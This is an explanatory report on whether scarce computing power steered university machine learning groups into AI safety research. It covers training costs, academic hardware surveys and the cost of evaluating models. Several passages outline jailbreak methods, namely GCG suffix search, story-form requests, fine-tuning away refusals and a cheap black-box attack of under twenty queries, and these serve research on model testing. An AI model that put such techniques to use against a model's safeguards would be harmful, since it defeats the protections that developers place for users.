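# Did a shortage of computing power push university machine learning groups towards testing and attacking language models?

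## What the claim says and how it could be tested

The safety turn in university machine learning is the move by academic research groups, mainly after 2022, into language model research that they describe as AI safety. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next words; ChatGPT runs on one. Some groups measure how finished models behave, some look for ways to make them misbehave, and others study how small ones work internally. Very few could train a frontier model, one of the most capable models at a given time, and companies build almost all of those.

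One explanation for university groups' turn towards testing and attacking language models is a shortage of compute, the processing power needed to train or run a model. The strongest form of the argument starts in the early 2010s, when university laboratories still built most of the notable models that used the most compute, as Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) found in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. Training then became too expensive for academic budgets, and companies took over. On this account, the university groups still had students to supervise and papers to publish, so they took up work that needs only a model someone else has paid to train, much of which is called safety research.

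The claim is that, with much more compute, fewer of these groups would have gone into safety. Showing that a group lacks compute and works on safety does not establish this, because the group might have chosen safety even with a full data centre.

### Finished models and what researchers do with them

Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage in making a language model. The model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine its output. They start at random values, and training adjusts them to improve the model's predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. *Performance of Small Language Model Pretraining on FABRIC* (2026) classes this as self-supervised training, meaning that the text itself supplies the right answers and nobody has to label it. Companies then add a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards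 the model for good outputs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and harmless assistant.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a much smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes. A safety researcher might fine-tune one to see how few examples it takes to make it stop refusing dangerous requests.

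How much a researcher can do with a finished model depends on access. With black-box access, the researcher can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights or the activity inside the model. Developers released GPT-4 and PaLM 2 mostly in this way, through online interfaces, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Structured Access for Third Party Research*. Such releases make misuse easier to prevent and the product easier to sell, but they make independent study harder for outsiders. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. With suitable hardware, a researcher can then run the model, alter it and watch its internal activity, which *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes as much more invasive experimentation than a commercial interface allows.

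Three kinds of research on finished models recur in the safety turn. Evaluation means measuring what a model can do or how it behaves, usually with a fixed set of tasks called a benchmark. Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as a request in the form of a story. Others are found automatically. A method called GCG searches for a string of text that makes the model comply when added to the end of a forbidden request, and strings found on one model often work on others. Interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour by its internal workings, for example by locating the components that supply a particular fact. Interpretability generally requires access to the weights, whereas black-box access is enough for most evaluation and many jailbreaks.

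### The arithmetic of training

A simple rule gives the approximate cost of pre-training. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). This is close to the figure for a real model of that size. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models, puts Meta's Llama 3 70B at just under 10^25 FLOP.

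A university group with four A100s would need about 400 years to do the same training run. The A100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU) made by Nvidia, and GPUs are the type of chip on which most models train. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic could use roughly four GPUs at once. An A100 has a peak speed of about 312 trillion operations a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes that they reach 40% of the peak. Together the four then perform about 5 × 10^14 operations a second. The run takes about 1.26 × 10^10 seconds and uses some 14 million GPU-hours, the unit that computing centres use for allocations.

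By the same rule, fine-tuning this model on 10 million tokens would take the four chips a little over two hours. The model would not fit in the chips' memory without special techniques, but a small group could manage the computation for fine-tuning, though not for pre-training.

A model of this size is also well short of the frontier. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take the four A100s some 32,000 years. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a university with the same compute budget for two years would fall behind by a factor of 25.

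These figures for frontier models are uncertain. The Grok 4 estimate relies largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls vague, and outside estimates can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30, according to *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026). About half of the models that Ritchie charts have no estimate. Some recent models have needed less computing than outsiders assumed. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took under 10^26 operations each, and in many cases far fewer, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That figure includes the training after pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The largest models may have used more. Even so, four A100s would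 take over 6,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, so the lower figure makes no practical difference to a university group.

Each of these numbers covers one final training run and leaves out the developer's other spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only around a tenth of it went on the final runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Staffing adds to the gap. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that companies employ the dedicated engineers that large clusters need, while university groups usually do not, and a doctoral student there often works alone or in a small team.

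### Why finished models, and why safety

The claim combines two questions that could have different answers. The first is why academic groups study finished models instead of training new ones. The second is why they chose safety over other work they could do on a small budget.

If, as calculated above, pre-training a competitive model takes centuries on the available hardware, a group that wants to work on such models has to use somebody else's. Academics were already doing this long before the turn to safety. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers studying it at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. This research, known as BERTology, examined how BERT worked and how well it performed, and hardly anyone would have called it AI safety.

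The arithmetic does much less to explain why groups would choose safety, because a lot of other research also needs little computing power. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) lists language-model research areas, adapted from conferences' calls for papers. The list includes safety, along with methods for making models smaller and more efficient, the study of training data, learning theory, and work on factual accuracy and common sense. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), some natural language processing researchers suggested that conferences promote theory or work outside deep learning, and four proposed a separate track, for small models or for industry.

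Groups with little computing power can also train models, provided the models are small. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) argued that training large general-purpose models was already out of reach for the vast majority of AI researchers, but that they could still do some meaningful work by training smaller ones within an academic budget. *Performance of Small Language Model Pretraining on FABRIC* makes the same case for training on publicly funded test networks, and *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) describes a model with 135 million parameters trained on a single GPU. By the rule of six, training a model of that size on 10 billion tokens of text would take one A100 about 18 hours. A group that likes training models can therefore continue, but it has to give up competing with companies on capability, and some researchers may see that as no different from stopping.

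In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide a rough comparison of the computing power used in different kinds of research. They collected 5,889 accepted papers on large pre-trained models from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024 and recorded the number of GPUs where the papers gave one. Papers on pre-training reported significantly more GPUs than papers on fine-tuning or on the use of finished models. Papers on security had a somewhat lower median than papers in other fields, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used, so the study could easily have missed small differences. The available data suggest that the need for computing power is a barrier to pre-training, but they do not show that security work needs less of it than other work on finished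 models.

Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, needs almost no computing power, yet its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026). The combined share of robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60% over the same period. A falling share is compatible with a steady number of papers in a growing field, and the paper warns that its shares are unstable for years with fewer than 50 papers. Still, a shortage of computing power alone would not lead us to expect this pattern, which *Whose Safety?* connects with the arrival of chat models.

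The word "safety" is also hard to apply consistently. *From Insights to Actions* lists adversarial attacks under safety but puts interpretability under the "science" of language models, next to learning theory. Two groups doing the same experiments could therefore be classified differently. Part of the safety turn may be a change of label, which a shortage of compute would not explain well.

### Rival explanations

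Many safety researchers would say that they moved into this work because they came to think advanced AI could do serious harm, and that compute had little to do with it. Concern about risk has grown. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes how a wave of incidents with misbehaving models, together with faster progress, led some researchers and industry leaders to regard loss of control over AI as urgent. But Cotra is writing about the AI industry, not about professors. The most worried people may be missing from university departments, since many of them built an intellectual world of their own outside academia, according to Transformer, a news site about AI.

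Another possibility is that the groups kept using methods they already knew. Computer security researchers had long looked for inputs that make a classifier fail, and language researchers had long examined the inner workings of models to see what they had learned. What looks like a change of direction would then be a continuation of earlier research, with language models replacing image classifiers as the subject.

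Funding may also have influenced which topics groups chose. Allen and Taufer argue that where promotion depends on grants, faculty may reasonably pursue fundable work over the work they consider most important. This pressure increased in the 2025 financial year, when the US National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. Allen and Taufer present the effect on topics as something for the field to investigate, and they do not discuss safety specifically. The effects of funding and compute are also hard to separate, because universities need money to buy compute. Besiroglu and colleagues name limited funding as a key reason for the compute gap between universities and companies.

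Finally, the visibility of chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 could have drawn researchers to the subject. At the conferences that Hao and colleagues studied, papers on large pre-trained models went from 2% of accepted papers in 2022 to 35% in 2024. When a field moves towards one subject, every branch of that subject grows, including safety, so a rise in safety papers means little until it is compared with the rise in language-model papers generally. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) offers a good reason for the attraction, which is that interpretability and several neighbouring areas become more relevant as models improve. A contributor to ICLR Blogposts, the blog of a machine learning conference, gave a less flattering account in April 2025, complaining that academics had turned jailbreaking into a contest for slightly higher success rates, much as an earlier generation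 had competed on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet.

These explanations can all be partly true, even of one person. They do lead to different expectations, which the table sets out.

| Explanation | Who shifts | When | What happens when compute arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of compute | Groups with little compute, above all those that used to train large models | As training costs outgrow budgets, once usable finished models exist | Some groups return to training models |
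| Concern about risk | People with a record of worry or a clear change of mind, rich and poor groups alike | After warnings, incidents or jumps in capability | Groups stay in safety and run larger experiments |
| Existing skills | Groups with a background in security, robustness or model analysis | As soon as language models become worthwhile targets | The same methods, on larger models |
| Funding | Groups that apply to safety funders | After new calls for proposals, with a delay | Topics follow the terms of the next grant |
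| Visibility of chatbots | Groups of every kind, students and newcomers especially | Within months of ChatGPT | Groups stay with whatever is popular |

The column on timing is the weakest test of the three because ChatGPT, capable open-weight models, new funding and louder warnings all arrived within a year or two of one another. The shortage of compute already existed in 2021, so if it pushed groups towards safety after 2022, something else must have changed to make that possible. The obvious candidate is the supply of good finished models.

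Informed observers drew the opposite conclusion from the same shortage. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) described academics as well placed to research safety but likely to struggle with the expense and engineering work, and Besiroglu and colleagues still expected universities to scrutinise models less. The effect of a compute shortage depends heavily on access to models. A shortage can keep people out of safety research when they can't get access, and can steer them into it when they can download models or use them through a cheap subscription. Comparing groups with different amounts of compute but the same access to models is therefore more informative than comparing years.

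The best evidence should be what groups do when they receive compute, since this comes closest to an experiment. But donors may attach conditions. Besiroglu and colleagues recommended that public computing schemes favour interpretability, safety and security, and a group that stays in safety under such a scheme may only be following its terms. Grants may also be too small to restore the option that the group lost. At the efficiency assumed above, an award of 10,000 A100-hours provides about 4.5 × 10^21 operations, which is less than a thousandth of the 70-billion-parameter example but enough to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens. If a group spends such an award on safety, it has chosen safety over training a small model, which is weak evidence of what it would do if it could train a large one.

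## Surveys of the computing power academics have

The estimate that a typical academic can use about four GPUs at once comes from a survey reported in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024). The team, from Brown University's computer science department, asked 50 researchers at 35 institutions around the world what hardware they could use for their own projects. They circulated the questionnaire for three weeks in April 2024 by word of mouth, on Twitter and through Slack channels shared by academics at different universities. About 60% of respondents were doctoral students.

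The sample is too small and informal to give precise percentages, and people who were annoyed with their university's cluster may have been more willing to reply. The answers are still unusually detailed. Khandelwal and colleagues asked which GPUs people had and how long they could keep them, and both strongly affect what a group can attempt.

### What researchers had and what they used it for

The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. The most common models were Nvidia's RTX 3090, a desktop card that cost about $1,300 second-hand in 2024; the A6000, a workstation card at $4,800; and the A100, at $19,000. Only 10% of respondents could use the H100, then the newest data-centre GPU.

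Few respondents could rent more computing power, since 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Universities have a good reason to buy instead, because a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. But researchers who share a fixed stock of machines have to queue. One respondent described waits of two to three days, and another said that waits grew much longer before conference deadlines. The clusters available to 41% of respondents could not run a single job across several machines, which limits the size of model that a group can train.

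Two-thirds of respondents (66%) rated their access at 3 or lower on a scale from 1 to 5. This figure can suggest a worse shortage than respondents reported, because a 3 meant that they could run many, though not all, of the experiments they wanted. Only a 1 meant that they could not run most of them.

Between 70% and 80% used their GPUs for fine-tuning, for inference (running a finished model) and for training small models. Some 57% used them to analyse models, and 17% to pre-train models with fewer than 1 billion parameters. People could tick several answers. This is what we would expect if a lack of compute kept academics away from large-scale training, but we can infer little about safety from it. "Model analysis" could mean interpretability or checking why a translation system makes mistakes. A group that tests a commercial chatbot through its online interface needs no GPUs and would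 not appear in these figures.

Khandelwal and colleagues infer from the satisfaction scores that most respondents would run experiments that need more computing power if they had the hardware. They are probably right, but they did not ask respondents what those experiments would be.

### What four GPUs can train

The same team doubted the common assumption that academics cannot pre-train models at all, so they measured how long it would take to pre-train several models on this kind of hardware. Their main examples come from Pythia, a family of open language models built for research.

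For each model and set of GPUs, the researchers found the largest batch of data that fitted in memory, timed a few training steps on random data, and multiplied the time per step by the number of steps in the original training run. They then repeated the measurement with up to 22 combinations of memory-saving techniques. These included recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, dividing the model's training state among the GPUs, and moving part of that state into the computer's ordinary memory. Each technique normally slows training down, but it also frees memory for larger batches, which sometimes makes training faster overall. The tests covered nearly 3,000 configurations and took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

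Training Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion parameters, originally took three days on 64 GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that it would take 41 days on four A100s with standard settings, and 18 days with the best combination of settings they found. The table gives their best estimates, in days, for the whole Pythia family.

| Model | Four RTX 3090s | Four A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
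| Pythia-160M | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Pythia-410M | 35 | 12 | 3 |
| Pythia-1B | 77 | 18 | 4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 485 | 71 | 15 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,769 | 170 | 32 |

The 18-day figure is probably too optimistic. Khandelwal and colleagues put the training compute for Pythia-1B at 1.9 × 10^21 operations, which would take four A100s almost exactly 18 days even at their full rated speed. At 40% of that speed, the rate assumed earlier for the 70-billion-parameter model, the run would take about 44 days, close to the team's own figure for standard settings. A group planning to train Pythia-1B on four A100s should probably allow a month or more.

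Even so, a patient group with a decent machine can train a billion-parameter model. In 2024, a server with four A100s cost about $85,000, and one with two H100s, which would take about the same time, cost roughly $60,000. A $4,000 desktop computer with two RTX 3090s would take 108 days.

This does not mean that academics can build leading models again. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days, which is long enough to train the 160-million-parameter model but not the larger ones. An experiment on training methods also has to compare at least two training runs. And Pythia's developers used little text by current standards. OLMo-1B, a more recent open model of the same size, was trained on about ten times as many tokens, so by the same estimates training it would occupy four A100s for six months.

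Small-scale pre-training does allow careful study of how training works. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an influential model from 2021 that links images with text. Researchers first credited its success to learning by contrasting matching and non-matching pairs. It took about three years for controlled experiments to show that this method deserved less credit than they had given it. Academic groups could do more of this work, and sooner, if they were willing to pre-train.

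Only 17% of respondents reported any pre-training, even of models below 1 billion parameters. Some of the rest certainly lacked the hardware, but others may have had no interest in pre-training or thought it less feasible than it was. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that academics have little shared knowledge of what pre-training costs, and they regard this as itself a barrier. If they are right, a group could turn to other topics because it wrongly believes that nothing useful can be trained on four GPUs.

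### A larger survey that found less of a shortage

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier and larger survey, which gave a different impression. A team at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed people who build or study AI systems in the United States in mid-2022. The team gathered email addresses for about 27,000 authors at US institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and added nearly 3,900 industry researchers found through LinkedIn. 410 people completed the questionnaire, 274 of them in academia and 120 in industry, and another 123 completed part of it. If the team wrote to everyone on the list, fewer than one in fifty replied.

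Gelles and colleagues asked people how often in the past two years they had rejected, revised or abandoned a project because they lacked compute, data or available researchers. People had rejected and abandoned projects significantly more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. They had also revised projects more often for lack of data than for lack of compute, but about equally often for lack of compute and lack of researchers. Some 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute, but 76% had revised one for that reason at least sometimes.

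Respondents also favoured people over compute in other answers. Nine in ten said specialised knowledge or skill was very or extremely important to their most significant recent project, and about half said the same of large amounts of compute. Asked what they would spend money on first if their project's budget doubled, 52% chose hiring researchers or engineers and about a fifth chose compute.

The gap between universities and companies was also smaller than one might expect. For their most compute-intensive project of the previous five years, academics reported spending significantly less money than industry researchers, but the two groups did not differ significantly in GPU-hours. Academics more often said their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it, but they were not significantly more worried that a lack of it would limit their contributions over the next decade. CSET's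 own 2023 report on the survey adds that most academics did not consider compute a major reason to leave for industry.

Taken at face value, these results are evidence that compute was not the main cause of a change of direction in AI research as a whole. They are much weaker evidence about research on language models.

### Why the findings differ

Khandelwal and colleagues asked whether people could run the experiments they wanted, while Gelles and colleagues asked how often a shortage had changed a project and compared compute with other shortages. A professor who would like a larger cluster, but whose main trouble is finding good doctoral students, would therefore appear short of compute in the 2024 survey and fairly content in the 2022 one. The results were closest on the most similar questions, where 76% had revised projects for lack of compute and 66% rated their access at 3 or lower.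 In both surveys, a shortage seems to have made experiments smaller more often than it stopped people from working.

The 2022 sample also covered a much wider range of research. It included 151 people in computer vision, 143 in natural language processing, 80 in reinforcement learning and 72 in robotics, with some in more than one field, and 160 chose "other". Gelles and colleagues say they had too few language modellers to draw strong conclusions about them. Micah Musser, lead author of the CSET report, argued in the US newspaper The Hill that policymakers should respond to the field as a whole rather than to a few "important but anomalous" language models. That may be good advice for national AI policy, but this report is about the academics who test and attack those models. Outsiders cannot analyse their answers separately, because the public repository, CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, contains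 the questionnaire and the analysis code but, for reasons of research ethics, not the individual responses.

Gelles and colleagues finished collecting answers months before the release of ChatGPT, but the date probably matters less than it seems to. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* surveyed 312 language researchers a year earlier, in July 2021, and 57.4% said that in the past year a lack of compute had kept them from running experiments important to one of their projects. Of those who said how many GPUs they had, 62% had fewer than eight. Since language researchers were already reporting a shortage well before ChatGPT, field and wording look like better explanations than date. However, nobody put the same questions to the same group before and after the release, so the effect of timing remains a guess.

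The finding that academics and industry researchers used similar numbers of GPU-hours doesn't show that they did similar amounts of computing, because one GPU can do in an hour what another does in ten. According to the specifications Khandelwal and colleagues list, an H100 performs more than ten times as many operations a second as an RTX 3090. They estimate that four H100s would train Pythia-1B in eight days and four RTX 3090s in 77. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have been using cheaper and slower GPUs. They had fair reasons for preferring GPU-hours to spending, since more people could report GPU-hours (332 against 261) and someone using a university's own machines might enter a cost of zero.

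The questionnaire was also too coarse to identify the very largest users. Its highest category was anything above 500,000 GPU-hours, while the 70-billion-parameter training run described earlier would take about 14 million GPU-hours. So few people chose the top answers that the team merged the top two categories for one analysis.

Most of the "industry" respondents in these surveys do not work at companies that build frontier models. The 2021 survey found no significant difference in the number of GPUs between any pair of academic and industry groups, but 15 of the 229 people who answered that question had 86% of all the GPUs. These outliers were most common among researchers at large companies. An ordinary industry researcher may therefore be about as short of compute as an ordinary professor, while a few teams have far more than either. The averages are compatible with a very large compute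 gap between academics and frontier developers.

Researchers choose their topics partly according to how much compute they have. Gelles and colleagues found that the people who used the most compute worried the most about getting enough in future, and that academics among the heaviest users worried most of all. They suggest self-selection as one explanation, since people who choose topics or methods that need a lot of compute notice every shortage, while people whose work needs less have few shortages to complain about. In a 2024 AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?*, Gelles and Kinoshita put this more strongly, saying they thought academics with little compute had already adapted by choosing subfields and projects that need less, and had settled there.

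One respondent would have loved more compute but wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". The respondent added that there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects.

This comment is direct testimony that a shortage can steer someone's choice of work. It comes from one of 85 people who left comments, and the published remark does not give the field or say whether the projects had anything to do with safety. It is mainly useful for interpreting the other answers. A researcher who has already moved to topics that need less compute may truthfully report that they never have to reject a project for lack of it. So a low level of reported constraint could mean that compute had no influence on people's choices, or that it had influenced them years before. The 43% who never rejected a project for lack of compute probably include people of both kinds.

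Self-selection is still only a possible explanation for the pattern. Gelles and colleagues did not ask when or why people entered their subfields, and many will have chosen a topic that needs little computing power because the topic interested them.

### The gap up to 2026

There is little newer survey evidence on academics' hardware. In November 2026, Allen and Taufer still took their figure for GPUs from the April 2024 survey and called for new surveys, interviews or workshops on access to research. The closest thing to an update is Hao and colleagues' survey of 229 first authors in 2025, which also found that most projects used one to eight GPUs.

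*Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the capacity of university clusters grew by about 18% a year between 2020 and 2025, compared with 43% for national laboratories and 78% for industry. At those rates, capacity over five years would have multiplied by about 2.3 for universities, 6 for national laboratories and 18 for industry, and the ratio of industrial to university capacity would have grown almost eightfold.

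These growth rates are rough. Shu and colleagues also write that the national laboratories doubled their peak performance about every 18 months, which is 59% a year, not 43%. Their industrial examples include peak speeds for the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, while their laboratory figures come from a benchmark that uses slower, high-precision arithmetic. Some of the industrial growth may therefore reflect a change in what people count. The direction is hardly in doubt, though. Universities owned only eight of the 500 machines on the June 2025 list of the world's fastest supercomputers.

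A cluster's size is also a poor guide to what one group can use, because chemists, astronomers and biologists share it. According to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025), Australian institutions had an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users in 2024. That is about one for every three users, so someone who uses four at once depends on others not using any.

Universities now differ widely in the computing power they have. One respondent to the April 2024 survey taught at an American liberal arts college that had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s. Another worked in Switzerland, where universities were about to share 10,000 H100s. At the University of Florida, a group can buy five years' use of a GPU on the campus cluster for $1,200, because the university pays for power, cooling and staff centrally. Texas A&M University was investing $45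 million in a machine with 760 GPUs of the H100's generation. If each GPU ran at 40% of the H100's rated speed, the whole machine would need about ten months to repeat the 70-billion-parameter training run, compared with 400 years for four A100s. However, no university would give one group the entire machine for that long.

Research spending is following a similar pattern. Allen and Taufer report that the median at US computing departments with doctoral programmes rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025. In the most recent year, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while at the 10th and 25th percentiles it barely changed. National computing programmes do reach smaller institutions, and the NAIRR pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. But researchers at the most research-intensive universities used roughly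 three-quarters of the computing time on the older national systems between 2014 and 2023.

All the surveys were too small, and covered research topics in too little detail, to show whether groups at Florida or in Switzerland choose different work from groups at a college with one desktop computer.

Counts of models are the clearest sign of what universities have stopped doing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Epoch AI's list of notable models, which has 95 models for 2025 with a known type of developer. Companies alone built 87 of them (91.6%), companies and universities together built five, academia alone built one, and other organisations built two. Allen and Taufer note that Epoch AI had found no notable models from academia for 2024.

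Epoch AI's staff choose "notable" models partly by judgement, picking those that advance the state of the art, have historical significance or attract many citations. Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. It would usually leave out a billion-parameter model that a doctoral student trained to answer a scientific question. The list shows that academics have almost stopped building prominent models, but not what they work on instead. Among universities, Tsinghua and Stanford have produced the most notable models since 2014, with 26 each, followed by Carnegie Mellon with 25. If a lack of compute made any groups change direction, the groups at these universities that used to train such models are among the most likely to have done so.

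### The question nobody asked

None of the three questionnaires included a question on whether a shortage of compute had made anyone change subject. Khandelwal and colleagues asked 19 questions, mostly about types of GPU, how long people could use them and how the machines were connected. The 2021 survey of language researchers also had 19, on hardware, environmental concerns and peer review. Gelles and colleagues came closest by asking about rejected and abandoned projects, but they did not ask what people worked on instead. Someone who dropped a plan to pre-train a language model and wrote a paper on jailbreaking would have given the same answer as someone who dropped a large vision model and trained a smaller one.

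Each survey also questioned people only once, so it can't show whether the shortage of computing power or the choice of research came first. A researcher who was analysing language models with four GPUs in April 2024 might have been doing the same work with the same number of GPUs in 2019. Surveys of academics miss people who have left academia. Those who minded the shortage most may already have taken jobs at companies, so the finding that most academics would not leave over compute may come partly from asking only those who had decided to stay.

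It would be more useful to ask respondents what they would study with, say, 1,000 H100s for a year. Gelles and colleagues asked about a doubled budget, which is far too small to find this out. For a group with four A100s, doubling the hardware would halve the training time for Pythia-1B, but the 70-billion-parameter run would still take 200 years.

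## What it costs to test and attack language models from outside

A group that tests a commercial chatbot sends text to the developer's API (application programming interface, which lets one program use another over the internet) and pays for every token. Academics can often use a campus cluster at little cost to themselves, but they need cash to pay an API bill. Most of the academics in the April 2024 hardware survey had no budget for cloud computing, and many probably had little money for API fees either.

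### What a study consumes

The bill for using the model is a simple product:

model bill = tasks × attempts × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Input tokens are the question and any accompanying instructions or documents. Output tokens are the text the model writes, including its reasoning before it answers. Researchers run each task several times because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

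In November 2026 the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, each cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The Claude price is from Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the Astra price is from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models. GPT-6.2 Sol, a somewhat less capable OpenAI model, cost $2 for input and $10 for output.

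HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions that Artificial Analysis (2026) added to its index of model ability in October, can serve as the simple benchmark. Suppose that each question takes 500 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, most of them reasoning. At the higher prices, one answer costs 0.4 cents for input and 20 cents for output. Five attempts at every question, or 5,000 answers, cost $1,020 at those prices and $255 with GPT-6.2 Sol. Many safety tests cost less because refusals are short. If the questions are forbidden requests and the average reply is 500 tokens, 5,000 answers from one of the leading models cost $120.

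An agent is a model that works on a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Agents use far more tokens because the program around the model sends it the history of the task again at each step. When Artificial Analysis ran Claude Fable 5.2 through its whole index, the model processed 28.3 billion input tokens and produced 275 million output tokens, about one for every hundred of input, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Developers charge much less for text that their servers have recently processed. For Fable 5.2 this reduced price is $0.20 per million tokens, as Vonk reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (2026).

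Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 scientific research tasks for agents. Suppose each attempt uses 10 million tokens: 9.5 million input tokens at the reduced price ($1.90), 400,000 input tokens at the full price ($3.20) and 100,000 output tokens ($4.00). An attempt then costs $9.10.

| | Question benchmark | Agent benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 70 |
| Attempts at each | 5 | 5 |
| Tokens per attempt | 5,500 | 10 million |
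| Total tokens | 27.5 million | 3.5 billion |
| Cost per attempt | $0.20 | $9.10 |
| Model bill | $1,020 | $3,185 |

The token counts are assumptions, and the count for agents may be too low. Artificial Analysis measured a weighted average cost of $26.54 per task for Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting. If that figure covers one attempt, 350 attempts would cost about $9,300.

Running either benchmark costs far less than pre-training a model. The 70-billion-parameter training run described earlier would take about 4.4 million hours on H100s working at 40% of their rated speed. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, uses a rate of $2.50 an hour for its conversions. At that rate, the training run would cost about $11 million. The question benchmark costs about 1/10,000 as much, and the agent benchmark about 1/3,500.

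People's time can easily cost more than the model. If a person needs two minutes to judge an answer, 5,000 answers take 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. Multiple-choice questions avoid this, and many groups have another language model do the grading, which also costs money. PaperBench, which tests agents on replicating 20 machine learning papers, cost $66 per paper to grade with a small OpenAI model and about $830 with a larger one. Researchers still have to check the automatic grader against human judgement. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), a study of agents that find test answers online, used 160 hand-labelled questions to check one of its detectors.

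### What university projects have spent

The best public accounts of these costs come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Princeton University. The team ran nine models on nine benchmarks that covered coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average. An evaluation on ScienceAgentBench, the cheapest benchmark, averaged $13, while one on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks, averaged over $450. The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because it expected that combination alone to cost about $20,000.

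Much of the work was engineering. Setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week, and running the attempts one after another could take several more, so the team wrote software to spread them over hundreds of rented virtual machines. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard the results of one set of runs after paying for it, because they found that the agent's instructions contained examples from the test. The project had support from Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and two Princeton programmes, and OpenAI supplied API credits for testing its own models. A professor with only a standard grant and a share of the campus cluster could not have run this project.

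Large evaluations were expensive even before they involved agents. In 2022, Stanford University's HELM project put 30 language models through 42 sets of tests. This cost roughly $100,000 in API fees and GPU time, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, more than the price of a server with four A100s in 2024. API fees for a single model ranged from $85 to $10,926.

Smaller projects save money by testing less. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) tested commercial agents on only 200 questions because of the cost. Testing Google's Gemini Deep Research alone cost $200, or a dollar a question. The full analysis relied mainly on Tongyi DeepResearch, partly because of cost and partly because the researchers could observe its searches and control its testing more closely.

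### What attacks have cost

University jailbreaking studies have reported far smaller sums. The two described here date from 2023, and their results are historical because developers have since replaced the models and changed their defences. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, by Chao, Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, describes an attack that needed only black-box access and often succeeded in fewer than twenty queries. A later version of the paper puts the average cost at less than three cents and the time at about half a minute. It compares this with nearly two hours on a data-centre GPU for GCG, the automatic method introduced earlier, which needs a model's weights.

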